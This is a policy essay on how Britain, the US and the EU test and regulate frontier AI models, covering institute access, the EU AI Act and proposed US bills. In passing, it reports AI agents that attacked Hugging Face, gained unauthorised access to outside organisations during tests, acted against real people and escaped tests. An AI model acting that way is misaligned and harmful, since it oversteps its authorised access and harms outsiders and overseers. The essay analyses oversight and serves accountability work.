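UK AISI disclosed this quickly and fairly fully, publishing details of bad behaviour by a named company's model about ten days after the evaluation began. That is some evidence against critics' worry that an institute which depends on companies' goodwill will keep quiet. But keeping quiet would have been hard in this case, because outsiders had been affected and the institute's own precautions were partly to blame. Its routine findings about named companies seldom get such publicity.

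Voluntary disclosure works less well for incidents that happen after release, when no institute is monitoring the system. No agreement on pre-release testing would have alerted the Australian government to the Medicare breach any sooner, because the breach was not a test result.

The Trump administration has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. But on 9 October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear what penalty, if any, a developer would face for failing to report an incident.

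### How UK AISI lost access for 17 days

According to reports from 2024, most major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it wanted. Access then improved, and by the summer of 2026 Anthropic had submitted every model to the institute before releasing it. Outsiders cannot calculate how often other developers refused, because ministers will not say which models the institute tests.

Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before launching it to approved partners on 1 September 2026. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cited the Financial Times as reporting that comparable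 American organisations had received the model. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could have it for now, and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners.

In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. At that point, the British government could still treat Mythos 5.1 as an exception. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

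Three weeks later it was clearly more than an exception. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

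A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of Astra at the start of the month, unless American testers had finished with Astra first.

Access returned in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher writes that the change covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI.

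Cavanaugh and Camilleri use a figure of 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reported reversal. The institute would normally have expected to see the model before launch.

How much UK AISI lost depends on the model. It can still use models on general sale as a customer, but it lost the chance to find their faults before the public did, and probably access to the versions without safeguards that make tests of dangerous abilities informative. Mythos 5.1 was never on general sale, so the institute could not use it even as a customer. It also had the most reason to examine that model, given what Mythos models can do in cyberattacks.

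The reversal lets American developers give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times, but it doesn't require them to. UK AISI now needs permission for every test from the developer and, in practice, from Washington.

### Whether a British law would have kept access open

The companies interrupted access because their own government had asked them to, and an act of the British Parliament does not bind the White House. The interruption is therefore a weaker argument for a legal right to test models than it may seem.

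The reply is partly right, but how right depends on what Washington had done. Kelly and Stan both describe a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop. A company can decline a request, and a legal duty in Britain would have given OpenAI a respectable reason to do so. If the White House had used export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June, the companies would have had to obey, and a British statute could only have punished them for obeying.

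Suppose a British law barred the sale of any frontier model in Britain until UK AISI had tested it for 30 days. Trump's June order lets the US government vet a model for up to 30 days before release. If the US government insisted on finishing its test first, the British test would start when the model went on sale in America, and British customers would get it a month later than American ones. OpenAI would lose a month of British sales and have a reason to press the White House to let both governments test at once. A month's delay matters, but much less than losing the models altogether, which Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, fears.

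The same law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain, so a ban on selling it there would have been no threat. Britain would still depend on American consent for the most dangerous models, which developers release to a few approved organisations. The EU can compel access under its own law, but it could face the same problem if the US government ordered a developer to refuse.

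Narayan's lobbying worked, and defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly say that good relations restored access faster than a court case would have. But those relations had not prevented the interruption, and a law might not have spoiled them.

The reply also applies only to cases like September's. Reports of the failures in 2024 blamed the developers, and a statute would have applied to them directly. The reply also doesn't address the other things a law might require. Developers could report incidents to a British authority without handing over an unreleased model, and a court could order a faulty product off the British market whether or not UK AISI had seen it early. Both measures would need far less cooperation from Washington than early access does, and voluntary testing has been weakest at these two tasks.

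## How far the EU AI Act depends on technical capacity

The EU has legal powers to learn about incidents after a model's release and to take a model off the market, the two tasks that voluntary testing does worst. But officials can have these powers and still be unable to judge whether a developer's safety report is any good. If defenders of institutes are right, we should expect a binding law to work poorly wherever nobody has done the technical groundwork.

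The EU AI Act allows two tests of that prediction. Its duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and a small office now enforces them. Its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to begin in August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force six days earlier.

### What developers of general-purpose models must do

The Act sorts models partly by how much computing their training took, measured in floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. The Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, though the developer can try to rebut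 this. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk, or change the threshold as the technology improves.

Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will take before they start it, so they can tell early whether the extra duties will apply. As training becomes more efficient, capable models can fall below the threshold. The Commission can respond by lowering the threshold or naming a particular model, which is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, but it first has to notice that a smaller model has become dangerous.

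Article 53 covers every general-purpose model and mostly concerns paperwork, such as the training summary and information for companies that build on the model. Article 55 adds duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*). They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model.

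A lawyer can check compliance with much of Article 53, for example by confirming that a training summary exists. Compliance with Article 55 is harder to check. To judge whether a developer has done enough to limit its model's use in cyberattacks, an official has to know how such attacks work and how much the model would help an attacker.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies some of the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Independent experts finished it in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not.

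Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies. But the Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, and that other developers should expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta, which refused to sign, is still bound by the Act and has to show that it complies in another way.

The Code suggests that a law does not need an institute to go first. Its drafters produced a workable technical document a year before the institutes' international network published its guide to evaluation. But they left some of the hardest choices to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules against definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation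 and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

The number of attempts a developer gives a model can greatly change a test's result. If a model can break into a certain test network in 10% of its attempts, a developer that gives it one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while a developer that allows ten has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the model for cyberattacks, and an official who didn't ask about the number of attempts would learn very little from either report.

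### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from these developers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel formally alerts it to a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

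Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a violation lasting a year would have cost a developer of any size at most $365 million.

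Officials hope to settle most matters well before that point. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" and held them for a year before it could compel developers to act. In these talks, a developer explains how it assesses risks and officials suggest improvements. This is close to what UK AISI does by agreement, except that the developer now knows the Commission can compel it to act if the talks fail.

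### The people who have to use these powers

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ, partly because they cover different units. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

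*EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) reports 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports an expansion of 38 people, which may include some of the same posts.

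On any of these counts, the AI Office, which can recall a model, has far fewer technical specialists for advanced models than UK AISI, which has more than 100 but no recall power. Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Christoph reports that the think tank recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With 40 more posts, the two units would have about 111 people.

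The Office can also draw on outsiders. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and first met in the summer of 2026. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, has become the Office's lead scientific adviser. The European Commission has also invited firms to bid for technical work on AI safety, including one contract for testing the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors can add testing capacity quickly, but the Office still needs people who can specify a test and recognise a poor result.

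Several groups think that the EU can't yet check what developers tell it. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, with support from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing a developer used and how its models scored. Hungary has proposed the more direct solution of stationing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena.

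Europe's difficulty in getting access to Anthropic's Mythos shows how limited the AI Office was before its powers under the Act started in August 2026. IAPP reported that OpenAI had let the Commission use a new model, but the Commission was still pressing for access to Mythos. Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. UK AISI, a respected tester with no statutory powers, had got further than the Commission and was able to measure the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview.

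### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggested. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

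On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies. The questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). This was a sensible start for a small staff, because sending questions takes little testing skill and the answers give officials something to compare. Reading the answers is harder, since a staff of 71 has just over two officials for each of 30 companies, and those officials have other work.

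Two incidents from the summer then took up much of the Office's attention. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

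By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission did so after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. UK AISI could have reached the same judgement, but it could only have asked for more information, not required it.

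In November the Commission asked again, and it could compel an answer. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

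Eighteen weeks after its powers began, the Commission had used the first of them several times but had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) records criticism of both the pace and the resources of enforcement. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a fairer standard for judging that pace. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers under that law, and none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic open in December, the AI Office will have moved at about the same speed with a smaller and less experienced staff.

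Part of the difficulty is legal. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers contest the Act's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers these incidents. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. More engineers at the AI Office would not settle that argument, and a court might have to.

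### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems depend more heavily on harmonised standards than the rules for general-purpose AI models do. For a company that sells recruitment software, a standard would set out which checks on data quality and human oversight to run, and what to record. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

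National governments were late too. They were supposed to set up authorities to supervise most of these systems and to notify the Commission of a single contact point by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July, according to Reed Smith (2026). The table shows which parts of the Act the Omnibus delayed.

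| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
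| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces the new law's opening paragraphs, which give the official reasons for the changes. According to these paragraphs, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", and the changes would not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

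Digital rights groups disputed that while the proposal was under discussion, and called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms a rollback of rights. They have a point on the dates alone, because someone rejected by faulty recruitment software in early 2027 will have been without the Act's protection for longer than its drafters intended, even if the eventual standard is good.

### Missing groundwork or pressure from business

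One can read the delay as proof that a binding law can't be applied before its technical groundwork is ready, or as a concession to companies that wanted less regulation and had a respectable excuse for seeking it.

Good evidence supports the technical explanation for the delay. The standards were missing, and so was other material. Some users of high-risk systems, for example, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start, using a template from the AI Office. Uuk notes that the template was still a draft open for comment in November 2026, more than three months after that duty would originally have applied. The Commission had also first proposed to tie the length of the delay to the readiness of the standards and of the bodies that assess products, as one would expect if readiness was the problem.

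The EU was also under pressure from business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Omnibus also contains relief that late standards can't explain. It weakens companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, narrows the definition of a "safety component" so that fewer systems count as high-risk, and extends concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The final version also sets fixed dates, so the rules will stay suspended until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner.

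The companies asked for a pause in both the model rules and the high-risk rules, which helps to separate the two explanations. The model rules had a finished Code of Practice and began on time, while the high-risk rules had no standards and were delayed. If lobbying alone had been enough, both sets of rules should have been delayed. The test is imperfect because the companies probably did not care equally about both, since few of them train large models.

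The EU also had alternatives to a long delay. A company can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, though with less certainty that it has done so. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. But the Commission would have had to find staff to write detailed technical rules for hiring, education, credit and many other areas while the AI Office was struggling to staff its supervision of models.

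Most likely, missing groundwork made some delay hard to avoid, and concern about competitiveness led legislators to choose a long one and add other relief. The two causes also overlap. Company experts hold many of the seats on the committees that write standards, so slow progress there may partly reflect what their employers wanted. But legislators who only wanted to deregulate would probably not have used the same law to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

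No institute replaced the law during the delay. The official reasons do not include voluntary testing as a substitute for the high-risk rules, and the EU body closest to an institute was preparing to enforce the rest of the Act. A government can therefore delay AI rules for a year or more for reasons unrelated to an institute, so late legislation in a country that has one does not by itself show that the institute caused the delay.

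A stronger institute probably would not have prevented the delay. Institutes specialise in what frontier models can do, but the missing standards cover data quality, record-keeping and human oversight in products such as exam-scoring software. Few of UK AISI's cyber specialists could help much with those. An institute could have lent staff to the standards committees, as Araujo and colleagues suggested. The EU's experience is stronger evidence that a law needs technical groundwork than that an AI safety institute would supply the right kind.

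### One dangerous finding in three jurisdictions

Institutes' skills do match the law's needs for frontier models, and an invented case shows what each body could do. A Californian developer plans to release a model in three weeks. In a pre-release test, the model takes over a well-defended simulated company network without human help in six runs out of ten, which the previous model never managed. The testers check the logs and find no cheating. The developer replies that its filters will block such requests, and it wants to keep its release date.

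If UK AISI made the finding, it had access to the model only because the developer agreed. The institute can explain what it found, suggest better filters and offer to test them. If the developer still disagrees, the institute can warn ministers and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so that hospitals and energy companies have time to prepare. Ministers cannot order the developer to delay the launch. UK AISI could publish a warning, but that would put its future access at some risk. After the launch, it can keep testing the model as a customer. If the cyber bill became law with the amendments ministers proposed in 2026, they could perhaps inspect the developer and could order critical companies not to use the model, but everyone else could still buy it.

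CAISI would begin the same way, possibly with a version of the model without safeguards and help from specialists at other agencies. It can't order a delay either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose export directive took Fable 5 off the market within days of its launch in June 2026. The White House could also ask the developer to limit the release to approved customers, as it asked OpenAI. The government could therefore act on CAISI's finding and stop the model faster than a European official could finish a formal request for information. But no one is obliged to act on the finding, and the developer has no published standard for what would satisfy the government.

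In the EU, the developer has duties before anyone tests the model for the AI Office. Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model itself and reduce the risks it finds, so it could not lawfully ignore a result like this one if it meant to sell the model in Europe. The Office would probably start with a technical dialogue and ask for the evidence for the filters. It could then demand the test records under Article 91 and, if these were inadequate, evaluate the model or have experts from the Scientific Panel do so. If the risk proved serious, the Commission could accept a binding commitment from the developer, for example to offer the model only to vetted security firms, or order the developer to reduce the risk.

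The developer doesn't need the Office's approval to launch, though. If officials are still reading when the three weeks run out, it can release the model and argue later. The Commission could then restrict, withdraw or recall the model and fine the developer, up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Its inquiries into the summer's incidents had lasted much longer than three weeks without reaching a formal investigation. The Commission might act faster if it had a clear result on a model about to go on sale, but it hasn't yet shown that it can.

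How far the Office can get along this path depends on its technical capacity. The developer's lawyers would ask whether the simulated network resembled a real one, and whether the testers had tried the model with its filters on. If, again with invented figures, answering such questions took four cyber specialists a month for each model and the Office had eight, it could deal with two models a month, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI launched three on 22 September 2026 alone.

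Even a prompt and well-founded EU order would have limited effect on this danger. It would keep the model off the European market, but a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. Of the three governments, only the American one could stop the developer from offering the model to the rest of the world.

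## Whether the tester should also be the regulator

People who want both an AI safety institute and a binding law disagree about how much enforcement power the tester should have. The EU's AI Office can test a model and take part in punishing its developer. Australia plans to divide those jobs between two bodies, and some American proposals would make testing compulsory but give the tester no power over what happens afterward. The choice affects how frankly companies talk to testers, where scarce experts work, how quickly anyone can act on a finding and who is accountable for mistakes.

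### Three designs

The campaign group ControlAI wants the same body to test AI models and enforce safety standards. In Britain, it would give UK AISI the authority to enforce standards for frontier models. In the United States, it would make CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, an independent statutory agency with similar authority and move it out of the Commerce Department.

Australia has chosen to separate testing from regulation, with its institute checking models and a new regulator imposing penalties. The Ada Lovelace Institute now favours a dedicated regulator for Britain too. The report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee fits this design best. The committee wants statutory powers over developers, but it also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and talent that UK AISI's work depends on, which is easier if another body holds the powers.

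In the United States, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a law that would make tests compulsory but give the tester no power to punish. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer whose systems crossed a computing threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. The programme would run standardised and classified tests and collect data on how likely a system is to cause harm. A developer that took part would apparently have complied even if its system did badly. The department would then draw up a plan for permanent oversight, so the bill leaves the harder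 decision about dangerous models to a later Congress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the bill a great first step. But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* objects that the bill would not require developers to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal the American non-profit published on 4 December 2026, would cover internal use. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, and ban the most dangerous ones outright. The ban makes the proposal much stronger than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and it also gives the tester more power. If the law relies on test results to identify which systems are dangerous enough to ban, the tester has much of a regulator's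 influence even if another official signs the order. CAISI was in roughly this position in June, when the government waited for it to assess a filter before letting Fable 5 back on the market.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills in Congress that combine these designs in different ways: the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which means Lori Trahan has dropped the preemption that made the July version of FRONTIER controversial.

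| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, then the AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission, which includes the AI Office |
| Australia's plan | The AI safety institute | Not yet clear; a new regulator would impose penalties |
| Risk Evaluation Act | A Department of Energy programme | The bill bars deployment by developers that don't comply |
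| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight of AI development. CAISI would then set rules for the companies it tests, which is close to ControlAI's design, although the secretary would still decide whether to block a release.

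### How each design would work in practice

The usual argument for separating testing from regulation is that companies are more open with a tester that cannot fine them, and a little evidence supports this. UK AISI could test Mythos Preview while the European Commission, which was soon to gain enforcement powers, was still asking for access. But UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for years and the Commission had not, which might explain the difference just as well.

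Separation also helps only if the law limits what the institute tells the regulator. Suppose an engineer knows that a filter failed in a private trial. If the institute must report everything, the engineer will be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. If the institute may keep the information to itself, the regulator could allow a model that the institute knows is faulty. As a compromise, the institute could report every serious danger, and the law could bar the regulator from using volunteered information as evidence for a fine. The regulator could still demand the company's records and build a case from those.

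Hawley and Blumenthal's programme might learn more from companies than the AI Office would, since a poor test result would not by itself lead to a fine. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would remove much of that advantage, because a company that expects a test to end in a ban will prepare for it with lawyers, whoever runs the test.

A single body makes the best use of experts, because the people who understand a test can also draft the demand to the developer. Two bodies would each need people who can read a result critically, and would recruit them from the same small pool. Araujo and colleagues based their argument for separating the roles on access to companies, but either choice may also cause staffing problems. Combining the roles would give UK AISI researchers more work answering developers' lawyers, which those who joined to study models may not want. The AI Office does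 both jobs and has still had trouble finding enough specialists.

The Department of Energy would start with an advantage in some tests because it runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and has scientists who can work with classified material. That experience would be far less useful for testing whether an AI agent deceives its operators.

A body that can act on its own findings doesn't lose time passing them to another body. It still has to follow its procedures, and in its first four months the AI Office mostly sent questions. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, evaluators might not be working inside the companies until mid-2028. Until then, the secretary could stop models but would depend on voluntary tests to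 know when to do so. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would have to open much sooner, within 90 days of enactment, but that leaves very little time to hire people and design tests.

Accountability is simplest when one body both tests and regulates, because a minister or a parliament knows whom to blame. But that body then judges its own work. If UK AISI had been Britain's AI regulator when agents in its cyber tests acted against real people, it would have had to decide whether its own precautions broke the rules. A separate regulator could have investigated. In a divided system, each body may assume the other is dealing with a danger, so the law would have to set a deadline for the regulator to answer an institute's warning.

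The MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills avoid some of these problems by giving the testing to outside organisations, but they create another because a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Licensing helps, since a regulator can withdraw an auditor's licence. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wanted "truly independent monitors" inside the companies to evaluate risks and report them. Their independence will depend a great deal on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

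### What air accident investigation suggests

The United States has kept fact-finding and enforcement separate in aviation for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. The Board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress passed a law making the Board fully independent, because investigators sometimes have to criticise the department's own regulators.

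The Board can compel people to give evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Airlines and manufacturers lend their specialists to its investigations, so it works closely with industry. The law also bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's accident reports as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to be defensive.

The crash of TWA Flight 800 shows the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators suspected that vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank had ignited. In December, long before they finished their report, the Board recommended that the FAA require airlines to keep explosive mixtures out of fuel tanks. The FAA issued a rule requiring this for many airliners in July 2008. Part of the delay was technical, because engineers needed years to develop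 a system that airlines could afford. But the Board could only recommend the change, and for almost 12 years passengers flew in aircraft with a danger that its investigators had described.

A government could copy the Board's independence and its protection for candid witnesses. But the Board has a legal right to evidence, so it is not a precedent for an institute that depends on a developer's consent. Its success supports separating investigation from punishment, but does not show that an investigator can manage without legal powers.

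The Board also mostly works after something has gone wrong. The FAA, which is the regulator, must certify a new type of aircraft before it may carry passengers, and it relies heavily on the manufacturer's tests. Pre-deployment evaluation of AI models is closer to certification than to accident investigation. The aviation precedent therefore supports an independent investigator for AI incidents more than it supports taking release tests away from a regulator. UK AISI could be a natural body to hold Britain's proposed powers to review serious AI incidents, provided that someone else investigated any incident in its own tests.

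The remaining difference is how long the products stay in use. An airliner can fly for decades, so a rule that arrives after 12 years still protects many passengers, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. If an AI institute can only make recommendations, the regulator would need a short deadline for responding to them. Otherwise, the advice would often be about a model that is no longer sold.

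### New names and new missions

A government can later change the tester's purpose, whichever design it chooses. Britain and the United States both did so in 2025 without a legislative vote.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

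The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This gives the institute an official reason to oppose binding rules abroad, which is a more direct link to weaker regulation than critics have found in Britain.

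The new names poorly describe what the two bodies did next. UK AISI kept studying loss of control, and its directors warned the prime minister about it in November 2026. CAISI signed more testing agreements than its predecessor had. The narrower remit had more effect on subjects dropped from it, such as bias, because staff had less reason to start work on them.

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out President Trump's new executive order on testing. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. Some officials thought the executive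 order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

This pressure came from the White House, whereas critics usually describe pressure from developers. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. The pause may have had a security reason, since detailed reports on what a model can do in a cyberattack could help attackers. But a complete pause would also have held back the methods and general findings that legislators need, while Congress was considering whether to build a law around CAISI.

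### Whether a statute protects an institute

CAISI was easy to redirect partly because no law sets out its duties. The draft Great American AI Act would have done so. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a "quasi-regulatory" role. A later commerce secretary would then have needed Congress to abolish CAISI or take away its duties, but could still have chosen its director and influenced its priorities. That is presumably why ControlAI wants the agency outside the Commerce Department.

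To prevent another pause like June's, Congress would need to be more specific. If a statute required CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within, for example, 60 days, with an exception for details that would help an attacker, it would be much harder for officials to order CAISI not to publish. A statute saying only that CAISI "may" publish its findings would give it almost no protection.

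The AI Act protects the AI Office's legal duties better than it protects the judgement of the people who carry them out. The EU's governments and Parliament needed about eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus, which gave critics time to object in public, and the changes left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. In Washington, officials apparently needed only an instruction to stop CAISI from publishing. But the Omnibus also shows that a legislature under pressure can weaken a law it passed only two years earlier, and the Act does not guarantee the Office a particular number of staff. The Office is also part of the Commission, whose leaders have to consider trade with the United States as well as safety.

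A statute can establish an institute without giving it any power over companies. The British government once promised its institute a statutory footing, and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim as strengthening the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. Such a law would have made UK AISI harder to close or redirect but left its access to models as uncertain as before. Britain has no such law, so a prime minister who disliked the directors' letter of November 2026 could change the institute's remit as easily as Kyle did.

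### Money, jobs and closeness to industry

An institute with a secure legal basis can still adopt the industry's views. The most direct evidence of this risk is Chris Canal's account of British officials leaving suddenly for OpenAI. He told Axios that some gave two weeks' notice or less, but this is one contractor's experience, and he did not say whether the officials worked at UK AISI. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient with a likely employer, and one who leaves takes knowledge of how the government tests models.

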